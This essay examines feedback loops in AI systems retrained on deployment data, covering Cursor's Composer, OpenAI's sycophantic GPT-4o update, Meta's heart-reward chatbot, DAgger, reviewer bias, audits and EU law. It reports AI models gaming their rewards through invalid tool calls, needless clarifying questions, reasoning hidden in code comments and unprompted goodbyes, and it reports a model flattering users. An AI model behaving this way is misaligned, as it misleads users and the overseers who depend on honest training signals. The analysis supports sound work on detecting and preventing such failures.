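Slower changes in programmers' behavior could distort the reward. Suppose programmers at first accept 20 percent of a doubtful kind of suggestion, but accept 30 percent once they trust the assistant and check its code less carefully. Under Cursor's simplified rule, the expected reward rises from −0.05 to 0.05, so training makes these suggestions more common even though the code is no better.

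### Composer and the exploits in its reward

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that carries out requests over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing code. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training it on large numbers of simulated coding sessions. Simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer, so Cursor added training on real sessions, a method it described in March 2026.

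*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version, partly on tasks based on its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if there is no serious decline. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the version being trained, and this reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

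Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These figures also come only from the company, which gave no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. Lasting edits are better evidence than a single key press, because the code has to survive the programmer's later work. But the share of edits that last can also rise because the agent attempts less. Suppose an agent makes 80 safe edits, each with a 90 percent chance of staying, and 20 risky ones, each with a 40 percent chance. On average, 80 of the 100 stay. If the agent makes only half of the risky edits, 76 of 90 stay, so the share rises to 84 percent even though four fewer useful edits remain.

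Cursor found two ways in which Composer avoided bad scores without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call, so an invalid call had the same effect on training as a score of 0. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a task has a 20 percent chance of success. A proper attempt then has an expected score of −0.6. Training makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely and invalid calls more likely, because invalid calls are never penalized. On a task with an 80 percent chance of success, a proper attempt has an expected score of 0.6, so the problem appears mainly on tasks the model would probably fail.

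Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also scores −1, even the attempt at −0.6 is better. A score of −0.3 would not have removed the incentive to make invalid calls, because it is still higher than −0.6.

In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but Cursor says that a quirk of the reward meant the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

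Cursor did not publish the reward rule, but scoring each edit against the recent average would make the agent edit less often. Suppose four equally common kinds of edit have values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and asking a question counts as neutral. The average is 0.6, so the agent learns to ask questions instead of making the two worst kinds. The average of the remaining edits is then 0.8, so the 0.7 kind scores below average and the agent stops making it too. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, but gave no details of the new rule.

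Both exploits arose because the agent could choose an action that the reward did not penalise. Tab can also avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, which scores 0, but Cursor wants the model to use that option. An agent has much less reason to do nothing when a user has asked it to do a job.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live data makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because real users object when the work is bad. They say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, but that condition is hard to meet. Engineers noticed the falling edit rate because they were tracking it, whereas a programmer who gets one unnecessary question can't know that everyone else is getting more of them too.

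Simulated training also produces exploits. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions versions that wrote long chains of reasoning into code comments or used only the terminal, so Cursor added more rewards. Fast training on live use at least lets a company release corrections quickly. By contrast, OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of its models' goblin habit, so it had to suppress the habit in its coding product with an instruction in the prompt.

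Cursor's accounts describe the loops before SpaceX acquired the company (Channel Insider, *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*), so they are not evidence of how Cursor trains its models now.

### Approval as a reward for chatbots

Programmers have a reason to reject code that fails to run, but users may like a chatbot's flattery, so their reactions can reward it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

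OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. A small group of users liked the new version in an A/B test, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called that decision wrong.

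Unlike Cursor's results, this episode has been examined by outsiders. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate people. After an internal inquiry, OpenAI concluded that training had put too much weight on the conversations users liked.

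The A/B test was a poor check on the reward because both measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. Vocal users complained within days of the full release, which gives some support to Cursor's view that users expose bad behaviour, but they complained in public rather than through the ratings.

Meta ran a more controlled experiment on the same kind of reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving that prediction a different weight in each version's reward, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

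| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Most of the visible change was a more cheerful tone, but the version with the highest weight also ended conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye in every message. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training therefore rewarded goodbyes, even though saying goodbye early does not make a conversation pleasant.

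The heart predictor had seemed trustworthy because, across ten earlier chatbots, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But Han and colleagues had not trained any of those chatbots to win hearts, so the correlation could not show whether the predictor would stay accurate once a model was optimised against it.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an optional trial phase and announce even small updates. OpenAI had said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That alone might not have stopped the update, since users were also more likely to return daily to the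 flattering version.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when the less flattering GPT-5 replaced that version in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

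## Human supervision as a source of independent evidence

A chatbot can win users' approval without giving better answers, so approval is weak evidence of quality. An expert can provide stronger evidence by stating what the right answer or action would have been. If the expert makes that judgement independently of the model's output, retraining on it can correct the model's mistakes. Otherwise, the expert's judgement can bring those mistakes back into the training data.

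### An expert who labels the situations the learner reaches

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose it learns to steer a racing kart from recordings of a good driver. The driver keeps the kart near the middle of the track, so the recordings rarely show how to get back from the edge. After a small steering mistake, the kart drifts into situations the recordings don't cover, where the program makes more mistakes.

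Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the developer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
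4. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the learner on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best in a separate test.

The learner's decisions determine which situations enter the data, but they don't affect the right action in a given situation. In terms of the watch-time recursion, β is zero for the labels.

Ross and colleagues compare the learner's total cost with the expert's, counting at most 1 for each step. For a task of T steps and an error rate of ε per step, the extra cost is at most

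plain imitation: T²ε

DAgger: uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, the limit for plain imitation is 100 mistakes, one at every step. If u is 1, the main term in DAgger's limit is one mistake. The limit of 100 is a worst case. A learner that has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers makes about 37 mistakes on average.

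The comparison also assumes that ε is the same in both formulas, although it measures a different error rate in each. For plain imitation, ε is the error rate in situations the expert reaches. For DAgger, it is the lowest error rate any single version of the learner could achieve across all the situations reached during training. A learner too simple to handle both the middle of the track and its edges will have a higher ε for DAgger than for plain imitation.

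The guarantee also requires an expert who can label every situation, including ones that no expert would get into. Mistakes must be recoverable, because if one wrong turn wrecks the kart for good, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds its average loss comes close to that of the best single version chosen in hindsight. The guarantee covers only the best version in the sequence, which may not be the last. It limits only how far the learner falls short of the expert, so it does not help if the expert is wrong.

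In the kart test, recording more of the expert's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger and one lap per round, the kart almost never left the track after five rounds and never did after 15. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., plain imitation left Mario stuck against obstacles that the expert had always jumped from a distance. That expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It could label 5,000 situations in each of 20 rounds, which few human experts could do.

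### Expert corrections in a fraud system

*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu et al., 2026) describes a working system in which experts' corrections feed retraining. The Chinese online retailer JD.com uses a language model to investigate suspicious orders. The model writes an analysis of each case and judges it benign or malicious. Experts see this verdict during their routine review and briefly correct any mistakes. JD.com can immediately add new knowledge, such as a description of a new kind of fraud, to a reference database. It also periodically retrains the model to prefer the expert-approved analysis to the model's first draft.

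The first two rows of the table come from a test on 1,000 cases labelled by experts, and the other rows from a live trial that randomly assigned cases to the older system or to SHERLOCK.

| Measure | Older system | SHERLOCK |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cases caught | 82% | 84% |
| Benign cases wrongly flagged | 4% | 10% |
| Analyses that experts accepted | 31% | 82% |
| Average review time | 15.24 minutes | 3.13 minutes |
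| Cases reviewed per day | 945 | 4,600 |

Experts accepted SHERLOCK's work far more often than the older system's, although the verdicts were no more accurate overall. This is probably because they were also judging the explanations, which the older system assembled from templates. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how many verdicts are right. Both daily case totals took about 240 hours of expert time, so the increase in cases comes entirely from shorter reviews.

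The system tracks the acceptance rate over the past seven days and starts retraining when that rate falls 5 percent below its stable level. The rate fell this far twice during a 90-day period and recovered after each retraining, settling at 86 percent the first time and 87 percent the second.

The live trial had a control group, but Lu and colleagues don't describe one for the 90 days. Without one, the rise could reflect a better model, easier cases or more lenient experts. They take the gradual recovery over about seven days after an update as evidence that retraining works, but a seven-day average would take seven days to climb even if the improvement were immediate. Repeating the test on expert-labelled cases after each update would be a better check.

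### Robots that learn from takeovers

Labelling every situation is slow, so robot researchers usually let a person watch and take over when something goes wrong. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-armed robot that retrains on such takeovers while it works. The system labels each step according to whether the person or the model controlled it, and the model learns from both kinds of labelled data. When the robot later works alone, it runs with the label set to "human".

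When a robot was learning to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder, a person controlled only 3.7 percent of the recorded steps. After training on all the steps, with labels showing who controlled each one, the robot reached 80 percent of the task's milestones in 20 attempts without help. It reached 65 percent when trained without the labels, and 67.5 percent when the new data included only the steps the person had controlled. The labels thus made the model's own actions useful as training data, at least on this task.

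On all four tasks, the robot did better with this method than with an equal amount of extra demonstrations, which supports DAgger's central idea. But constant updating added little. When Gu and colleagues collected all the takeovers before retraining the model, the robot completed at most two fewer of its 20 attempts on any task. They trained only on attempts that the operator had confirmed as successful, which they acknowledge may bias the data.

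A human takeover also does not always improve the robot's performance. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people with remote-control experience supervise a simulated robot, and scored each action with a reference model trained separately on the same tasks. The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant, and 30 percent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The reference model may undervalue some sound corrections, for example when a person grasps an object from the left and the model scores a grasp from the right higher. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, likewise treats human corrections as mixed in quality.

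Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections as hints. The robot gets a small bonus for actions that a person took, so it tries them more often, but a separate estimate of the chance of completing the task keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover. Otherwise, the robot learns to get into trouble because a rescue follows. A robot trained this way put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of attempts, compared with none for the best competing method.

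Other researchers are automating the supervisor. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a second model to notice unproductive attempts and make most of the corrections, which cut human interventions by 57 percent and raised the average success rate by 8.6 percent. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the correcting model learns at the same time as the robot's own model, and a person still steps in when needed. This saves labour, but the corrections are less independent because both models learn from the same robot's experience and may share the gaps in that experience.

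### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A DAgger expert decides what should be done in a given situation, while most reviewers of AI output have the easier task of judging whether the model's answer is acceptable. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's suggestion, but the researchers had written the suggestions and knew which were wrong.

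The workers caught 82 percent of mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. If a model learned the most common reviewed answer for each kind of case, one round of retraining would stop it from consistently using the wrong year. But if it consistently misapplied a rule, 69 percent of reviewers would approve the error, and retraining would preserve it no matter how many similar reviewers the company hired.

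Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They let more errors through than the others but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower. The missed errors are a problem for retraining, which needs the right answer and not just a rejection. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of deference to the AI from that of the task's difficulty.

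Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) included an unaided group in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. They first analyse a company that retrains its model on decisions people made with the model's help. The next model is better if people improve on the advice and worse if they make it worse. Either way, the process can settle at a point where people no longer change the quality of the answers. The company sees that the model matches its experts, but it cannot tell from its records whether both are right.

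In an experiment by Sühr and colleagues, 1,408 people chose which of 18 items to pack into a knapsack with a weight limit. Without advice, they achieved 90.9 percent of the best possible value. They achieved 89.4 percent when the advised solutions reached 72 percent of that value, and 92.6 percent when the advised solutions reached 92 percent. The researchers conclude that repeated retraining would settle at around 92 percent, slightly above what people achieved alone. However, they did not run the retraining, and they trained the advising models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers.

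These results count against the idea that people always defer to a machine. But the participants could see the value of their own solution next to the value of the advice, whereas a doctor or fraud investigator has no such numbers to compare. Even with those numbers, some participants submitted the worse solution.

### Tired reviewers and retraining on approvals

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent may ask for approval many times an hour, and users start approving without reading. If the developer counts approvals as successes, retraining favours whatever a tired person will approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users then check those outputs even less carefully.

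The paper has evidence for the first half of this argument. It cites reports of "approval fatigue" and a study in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It also cites decades of research on automation, including Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automating a task leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they must step in. Some of the newer evidence comes from users' own accounts.

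The second half, in which retraining amplifies the problem, is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts make the amplification plausible, since both rewarded users' approval and produced worse behaviour. However, those users were reacting to conversations, and fatigue is not known to have contributed.

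A simple calculation shows why such a loop would be hard to notice. Suppose reviewers accept every correct answer and every error they miss.

| Situation | Model correct | Errors caught | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewers | 80% | 80% | 84% | 4 |
| Tired reviewers | 80% | 40% | 92% | 12 |
| Tired reviewers, worse model | 70% | 40% | 88% | 18 |

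The acceptance rate is lowest when supervision works best. It rises from the first row to the second and falls by less than 5 percent from the second to the third, so a trigger like SHERLOCK's would not fire at either step. Across the same rows, the number of wrong answers that enter the training data as approved examples more than quadruples.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. SHERLOCK's reviews were much shorter and its approval rate higher, but this compares two tools rather than one tool over time, and the reviews may have been shorter because a clear written analysis is quicker to check than raw data. Planted errors are a more direct test. If a company inserts 100 known mistakes and reviewers catch 40, it knows that they are missing more than half of such errors, whatever the acceptance rate. The planted errors must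 resemble real ones, since reviewers who spot mistyped numbers may still miss misapplied rules. The company also has to keep them out of the training data.

### Conditions for an independent review

The most important condition is that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. Suppose a reviewer who estimates a quantity gives the model's answer a weight of w:

reviewed answer = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × model's answer

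If the model learns the reviewed answers exactly, each round multiplies its distance from the reviewer's own judgement by w, the weight the reviewer gives to the model's answer. With a weight of 0.5, one eighth of the gap remains after three rounds. With a weight of 0.9, about 35 percent remains after ten rounds, and with a weight of 1 the model learns nothing. Partial deference therefore only slows the correction of numerical estimates, but it can completely block the correction of yes-or-no verdicts, because an error survives if most reviewers accept it.

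Judging first takes longer, but a company can do it for a small share of cases. At JD.com, 1 percent of the daily total would be 46 cases, which would take about 12 of the 240 hours if each took as long as under the older system. A month of these reviews would show how often SHERLOCK's results match an unaided expert's, to within about 2 percentage points. Experts who have worked with a model for months may still be influenced by it when they judge first, so Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without it.

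The cases that people review should be a random sample. Many companies send reviewers only the cases where the model's confidence is low. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases, reviewers receive the 100 with the lowest confidence, and they correct all 20 errors among them. If the other 900 cases contain 30 errors, the reviewed data will include none of them. A random 100 of those 900 would contain about three errors, and the chance of finding none would be about 3 percent. Even a random sample leaves out people who no longer apply or use the product.

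Independent reviewers can also share a mistake, so their judgements need to be compared with what actually happened. Sühr and colleagues suggest following up patients to confirm a diagnosis. This is difficult when the decision changes the outcome, as with the hospital alarm, or prevents anyone from observing it, as when a bank rejects a borrower. Unlike even the most careful reviewer, a random holdout can supply these missing outcomes.

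Finally, reviewers need the authority to stop or reverse an update. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override a single answer, but doing so doesn't change the model. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users despite its expert testers' doubts. SHERLOCK automatically starts more training when acceptance falls, which makes sense if fraudsters have changed their methods. But if the last update caused the fall, restoring the previous version may be better.

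Mitchell and colleagues say that reviewers should not benefit from approving the output or have targets that reward volume. Restoring an old model leaves the approvals collected under the faulty one in the database. The next retraining can bring the fault back unless the operator recorded which version produced each answer and removes the affected examples.

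## Data audits, damped updates and legal duties

An operator can remove a faulty model's examples from a database only if it knows which ones they are, and records of only the cases and their outcomes don't identify them. An audit for feedback loops therefore depends on what else the operator recorded while the model was in use.

### Recording what the model did

For each case, a useful log contains:

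- the version of the model that made the decision, and any other model that influenced it
- the decision, and whether a person overrode it
- the probability with which the system would have made that decision
- the outcome, or the reason there is none

Suppose a bank rates 2,200 applicants as risky. It charges 2,000 of them a higher interest rate, and 20 percent default. It charges the other 200, chosen at random, the ordinary rate, and 12 percent default. If the log includes the interest rates, an auditor can work out that roughly 8 of the 20 percentage points come from the bank's pricing. Without the rates, the auditor can see only that about 19 percent of the 2,200 risky applicants defaulted, and can't tell how much the pricing contributed.

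An auditor can use the decision probabilities to reweight the data, as in the correction for police patrols. That correction fails for systems with a fixed threshold, but the auditor can still use the log to identify the cases that had no chance of approval.

An auditor can find categories that are vanishing by comparing each group's share of the population, the applicants and the borrowers. Suppose seasonal workers make up 10 percent of a town's adults, 8 percent of the bank's applicants and none of its borrowers. The share fell from 8 percent to none because the bank refused these applicants or because they declined its offers, and the auditor can use the log to tell the two apart. The drop from 10 to 8 percent may mean that some seasonal workers have given up applying, or only that they want fewer loans.

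A log can also cast doubt on an apparent improvement. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) audited an AI agent that converts database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL and keeps a memory of its experience. As the memory grew from 0 to 311 entries, the agent's score on a fixed panel of tasks rose from 0.141 to 0.155. However, the memory held only counter-examples through the sixth of seven checkpoints, and just one verified entry at the seventh. The agent may have learned from its failures, but it had almost no verified solutions to build on.

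### Test sets from the same loop, and the price of a holdout

Developers usually test a model on records they kept out of training, which reveals whether it has merely memorised its training examples. This test does not reveal a feedback loop, because the earlier model's decisions shaped the test records too. In the watch-time example, a prediction of 20 minutes would match a test set perfectly, although half of that time comes from the platform's promotion.

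A model's test score can rise when a category of people disappears from the data. Suppose a bank has 900 salaried applicants, 95 percent of whom would repay a loan, and 100 seasonal workers, 80 percent of whom would. A model that predicts repayment for everybody is 93.5 percent accurate. If the bank stops lending to seasonal workers, the test set contains only salaried borrowers, and accuracy rises to 95 percent. The bank now turns away 80 people who would have repaid, and none of them appears in the test.

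A random holdout brings such cases back into the data. The bank would lend to some seasonal workers, chosen at random, whatever the model predicts. Suppose a repaid loan earns 100, a default loses 300, and the model predicts that only 60 percent will repay. If the prediction is right, 100 test loans lose about 6,000. If 80 percent repay, the same loans earn about 2,000 and the bank has found a profitable group of customers. A sample of 100 would usually give the repayment rate to within 10 percentage points, enough to tell the two situations apart. Holdouts can also harm the people in them, in ways the bank's accounts don't show: borrowers who default are harmed, and in the hospital example a holdout meant additional deaths.

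A holdout also loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidate updates all have a true success rate of 80 percent, and a developer tests each on 400 cases. The best score will average nearly 84 percent by luck alone. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper on continually learning agents such as robots, therefore tests a candidate on fresh cases after the developer has committed to it and keeps the audit results out of the learning loop.

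The same paper warns against gates that are too strict. A gate that rejects every update blocks the harmful ones but also keeps the model from improving. If a developer tests the old and new versions on 400 cases each and requires a statistically significant gain, an update that truly raises the success rate from 80 to 81 percent will pass only about one time in twenty. The paper recommends measuring how many useful updates pass the gate, as well as how many harmful ones do.

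### Measuring influence from three successive models

Hardt proved in July 2026 that three successive models can be enough to measure influence strength. In the watch-time recursion, the independent signal is the same in every round, so it cancels when an engineer subtracts one prediction from the next:

next change = β × current change

Suppose three successive predictions for a video are 10, 22 and 36.4 minutes. The changes are 12 and 14.4, so

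β = 14.4 / 12 = 1.2

signal = 22 − 1.2 × 10 = 10

The engineer now knows that plain retraining will make the predictions diverge, and that without the platform's influence the video would keep visitors for 10 minutes. If the predictions were 10, 15 and 17.5, the same steps would give a β of 0.5 and a signal of 10. The engineer could then calculate the fixed point of 20 instead of waiting for retraining to reach it.

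Hardt's basic formula pools all cases into a single β, which can mislead if influence varies between cases. For example, one video might have a signal of 10 and a β of 0.5, and another a signal of 12 and a β of 0.2. If both start from a prediction of 0, the first three retrained models give a pooled estimate of about 0.44, which is wrong for both videos. Calculating a separate ratio for each video would give the right values, but each ratio would be based on fewer viewings.

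The method can fail if the environment changes. Suppose promotion has no effect, but interest in the video rises from 10 to 22 to 36.4 minutes because its subject is in the news. The predictions are the same as before, so the formula again gives 1.2, although the true β is 0.

Noise can distort the estimate of β even when nothing else changes. With a β of 0.95, the predictions run 10, 19.5 and 28.5. If the third is one minute too high, the estimate becomes 1.05, and a loop that would settle appears to diverge. Later rounds give worse estimates, because the changes shrink as the predictions settle while the noise stays the same size. Control engineers add probing signals for the same reason. If the platform never shows a video, its prediction stays at 3, both changes are zero, and the ratio is undefined.

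A holdout can separate the model's influence from outside changes. Suppose the model currently predicts 10 minutes of viewing. Visitors who see the video promoted based on that prediction watch for 22 minutes, while a random group who see it without promotion watch for 10. Dividing the 12-minute difference by the 10-minute prediction gives a β of 1.2 from a single round. If the news were the cause, both groups would watch for 22 minutes and the estimate would be 0. The comparison assumes that promoting the video to one group does not affect the other, which would be false if visitors recommended it to each other.

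### Damping the updates

An engineer can also make the loop settle by damping the updates. Hardt's method adds a penalty on large predictions, an ordinary form of regularization, with a strength of δ. Retraining then gives

next prediction = (signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

With a signal of 10, a β of 1.2 and a penalty δ of 0.5, predictions that start at 0 rise to 6.7, 12 and 16.3, and eventually settle at 33.3. They settle from any starting value if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. The table shows other penalties for the same video.

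| Penalty δ | Distance from fixed point multiplied by | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | grows without limit |
| 0.2 | no fixed point | grows by 8.3 every round |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | settles at 33.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | settles at 10 |
| 2.4 | 0.35 | settles at 4.5 |

The stable prediction usually matches neither the signal nor the actual watch time. When the model predicts 33.3 minutes, for example, the signal is 10 minutes and visitors watch for 10 + 1.2 × 33.3, or 50 minutes. Removing the penalty to fix this error would restart the runaway growth. The prediction settles on the signal only if the penalty equals β, so the engineer has to measure β first. Once β is known, the engineer can also keep the penalty of 0.5 and multiply the stable prediction by 1 + δ − β, which is 0.3, to recover the 10-minute signal.

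For a ranking, the size of the predictions may not matter. If β is the same for every video, damping rescales all the predictions equally, so the best video still comes first. Hardt also analyses normalization, which rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. If the influence is positive and equal for every item, the relative predictions then approach those of the signal, however strong the influence is. If a click depends 90 percent on an item's position and 10 percent on its quality, the error in the relative predictions shrinks by at least a tenth per round, so 22 rounds are enough to reduce it about tenfold.

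The ranking can be wrong if influence varies between videos. With a penalty of 0.5, a video with a signal of 10 and a β of 1.2 settles at 33.3, while a better one with a signal of 12 and a β of 0.9 settles at 20.

Damping has limits similar to those of the measurement. If the environment changes and β rises above 1.5, a penalty of 0.5 is too weak and the runaway growth returns. Damping also doesn't remove noise. If each round's fit has an independent random error of about one minute, predictions that should settle at 33.3 minutes will typically be off by about 1.7 minutes.

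A strong penalty can also remove cases from the data. Suppose a platform sets the penalty at 2 to control its most sensitive videos, and hides videos with predicted watch times below 5 minutes. Without damping, the prediction for a video with a signal of 10 and a β of 0.5 would settle at 20. With the penalty, a first prediction of 30 falls to 8.3 and then 4.7, so the platform stops showing the video.

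### Staged release and rollback

Operators also need a way to undo an update. *Statement 25* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to keep version control of their AI models, which can include tracking the datasets. It also advises setting up ways to return to earlier models. The agency's *Statement 36* recommends shifting traffic gradually between old and new systems and reverting to the last stable version after a failure.

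A version history is easier to interpret if it records why the model changed. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that logs each request to change a training run, such as by lowering the learning rate, together with who or what made the request and whether it succeeded. Because this log covers the training process, it would not show which examples an earlier model's decisions had influenced, so an operator would also need a record of those examples.

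In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. This catches faults that appear immediately, but it can miss the effects of the model's own influence. Suppose 2,000 drivers leaving a concert use a navigation app, and the new version sends its users down a side road that can take 200 extra cars. If 5 percent of the drivers have the new version, 100 cars take the side road and arrive early. After the full release, all 2,000 cars take it and the road jams.

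Rollback can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested it on embodied agents (AI systems that control a body, such as a robot's) after an upgrade had met changes such as noisier sensors or delayed movements. Rollback succeeded in 79.6 percent of attempts, and the agents' task success recovered only partially.

In a feedback loop, the changes a faulty model has caused remain after an earlier version is restored. Applicants whom a bank's faulty model rejected may not apply again, and the records it produced stay in the database until the bank removes them. The earlier version may be faulty too. OpenAI replaced a flattering GPT-4o update with an earlier model that its chief executive also considered sycophantic.

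### Proposals for models that never stop changing

A safety evaluation describes the version tested. If a company releases a new version every two hours, a two-week evaluation will describe a model that the company has since replaced 168 times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it.

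The Oxford article suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns in use, replacing a single approval with continuous certification, and separating the parts of the model that learn from the parts that are responsible for its safety behaviour. It also proposes drift bounds, which trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the version evaluators tested. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed, and that constant testing could teach a model to pass the tests.

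The effect of a drift bound depends on the starting point it measures from. In the airline example, the number of protected seats fell from 80 to 60, 40, 20 and 0. A limit of 25 seats per update would never have stopped the decline, whereas a limit of 25 seats from the original 80 would have triggered a review on the third flight. That second limit would also have triggered a review if the change had been justified, for instance because business travellers really had stopped flying. A drift bound can't detect a problem when the world changes but the model stays the same.

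In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long simulated histories of use, pause learning at intervals to test each copy, and train a monitor to forecast how a deployed system will change. Developers could limit how much experience a system accumulates and add circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

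Pacchiardi and colleagues also explain why such tests could give false reassurance. A learning system may settle into any of several states, and simulations may never reach the harmful ones. If one history in 1,000 ends badly, 500 simulated histories have about a 61 percent chance of including no bad outcomes, yet among a million users, about 1,000 would be affected. Small differences between histories may also grow until long-range forecasts are useless, as with the weather. They recommend designing systems that are easier to predict, but note that adopting such designs would be voluntary for developers.

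### Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act specifically addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations (feedback loops)", or keep it as low as they can, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group of applicants and becomes more biased when it retrains on its own output.

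Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the duty binds providers, broadly the companies that develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider, while a bank that buys one is a deployer with other duties, although it may hold the loan records an audit would need. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not airline pricing or ordinary coding assistants.

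The clause covers online learning, in which a system updates as new data arrive. It is less clear whether a model "continues to learn" if its provider retrains it offline twice a year and releases each new version separately, even though the same feedback can occur. Nolte and colleagues suggest that loops in systems that receive no updates may fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life.

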